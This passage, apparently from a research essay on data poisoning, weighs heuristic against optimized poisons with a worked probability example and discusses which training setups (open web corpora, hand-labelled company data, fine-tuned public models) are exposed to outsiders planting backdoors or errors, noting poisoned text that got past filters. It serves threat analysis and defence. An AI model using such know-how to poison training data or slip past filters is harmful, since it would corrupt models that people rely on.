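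A small calculation shows how little a short record can prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers use heuristic and optimized poisons equally often, but victims notice half of the heuristic attacks and only one in twenty of the optimized ones. Ten out of every eleven attacks in the record would then be heuristic. If the record held three cases, the chance that all three were heuristic would be

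$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{3}\approx 0.75$$

The record would therefore probably contain no optimized attacks even if half of all attacks were optimized. The chance that every confirmed case is heuristic would fall below 10% only with about 25 cases, and far fewer have been confirmed.

This doesn't show that hidden optimized attacks exist, and heuristic attacks can be hard to notice too. The airport clerk's single mislabelled photo would change how the classifier labels one suitcase without affecting its overall accuracy, and the heuristic text in *Phantom Transfer* got past filters designed to detect it. An attack on a single input is hard to notice however the attacker made the poison. The known cases are compatible with the argument, but they support it much less than the evidence about access and cost does.

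### Web corpora and self-labelled datasets

The argument is strongest for models that learn from the open web. An attacker who posts text today can't know the architecture or training details of a model trained next year, because the developer may not have chosen them yet. Anyone can publish a page, and its author usually controls what serves as the label. The poisons have to pass filters, but they don't have to be disguised from human inspectors.

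The case is much weaker for a company that collects its own data and labels it by hand. In the survey, nearly half of the participants with closed training data used no public sources. Those who knew more about AI, or whose companies were further along in using it, tended to use less public data, though the correlation was weak (about −0.24) and the companies that train the largest language models are obvious exceptions. Outsiders can reach such a dataset only if the company accepts contributions, and then its staff decide the labels. A few correctly labelled photos with a plain patch seldom plant a backdoor, so an outsider who wants one has good reason to optimize. An insider can simply change the labels, but may also know the model.

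Many companies fall between these two cases because they fine-tune a public model on their own carefully labelled data. Outsiders may have no access to that data, but the public model was probably trained on web data. Carlini and Terzis found that, in image-text models, later training on correct labels doesn't always remove an error learned from the web. An airport that labelled every photo itself could therefore inherit an error from a caption someone posted years earlier.
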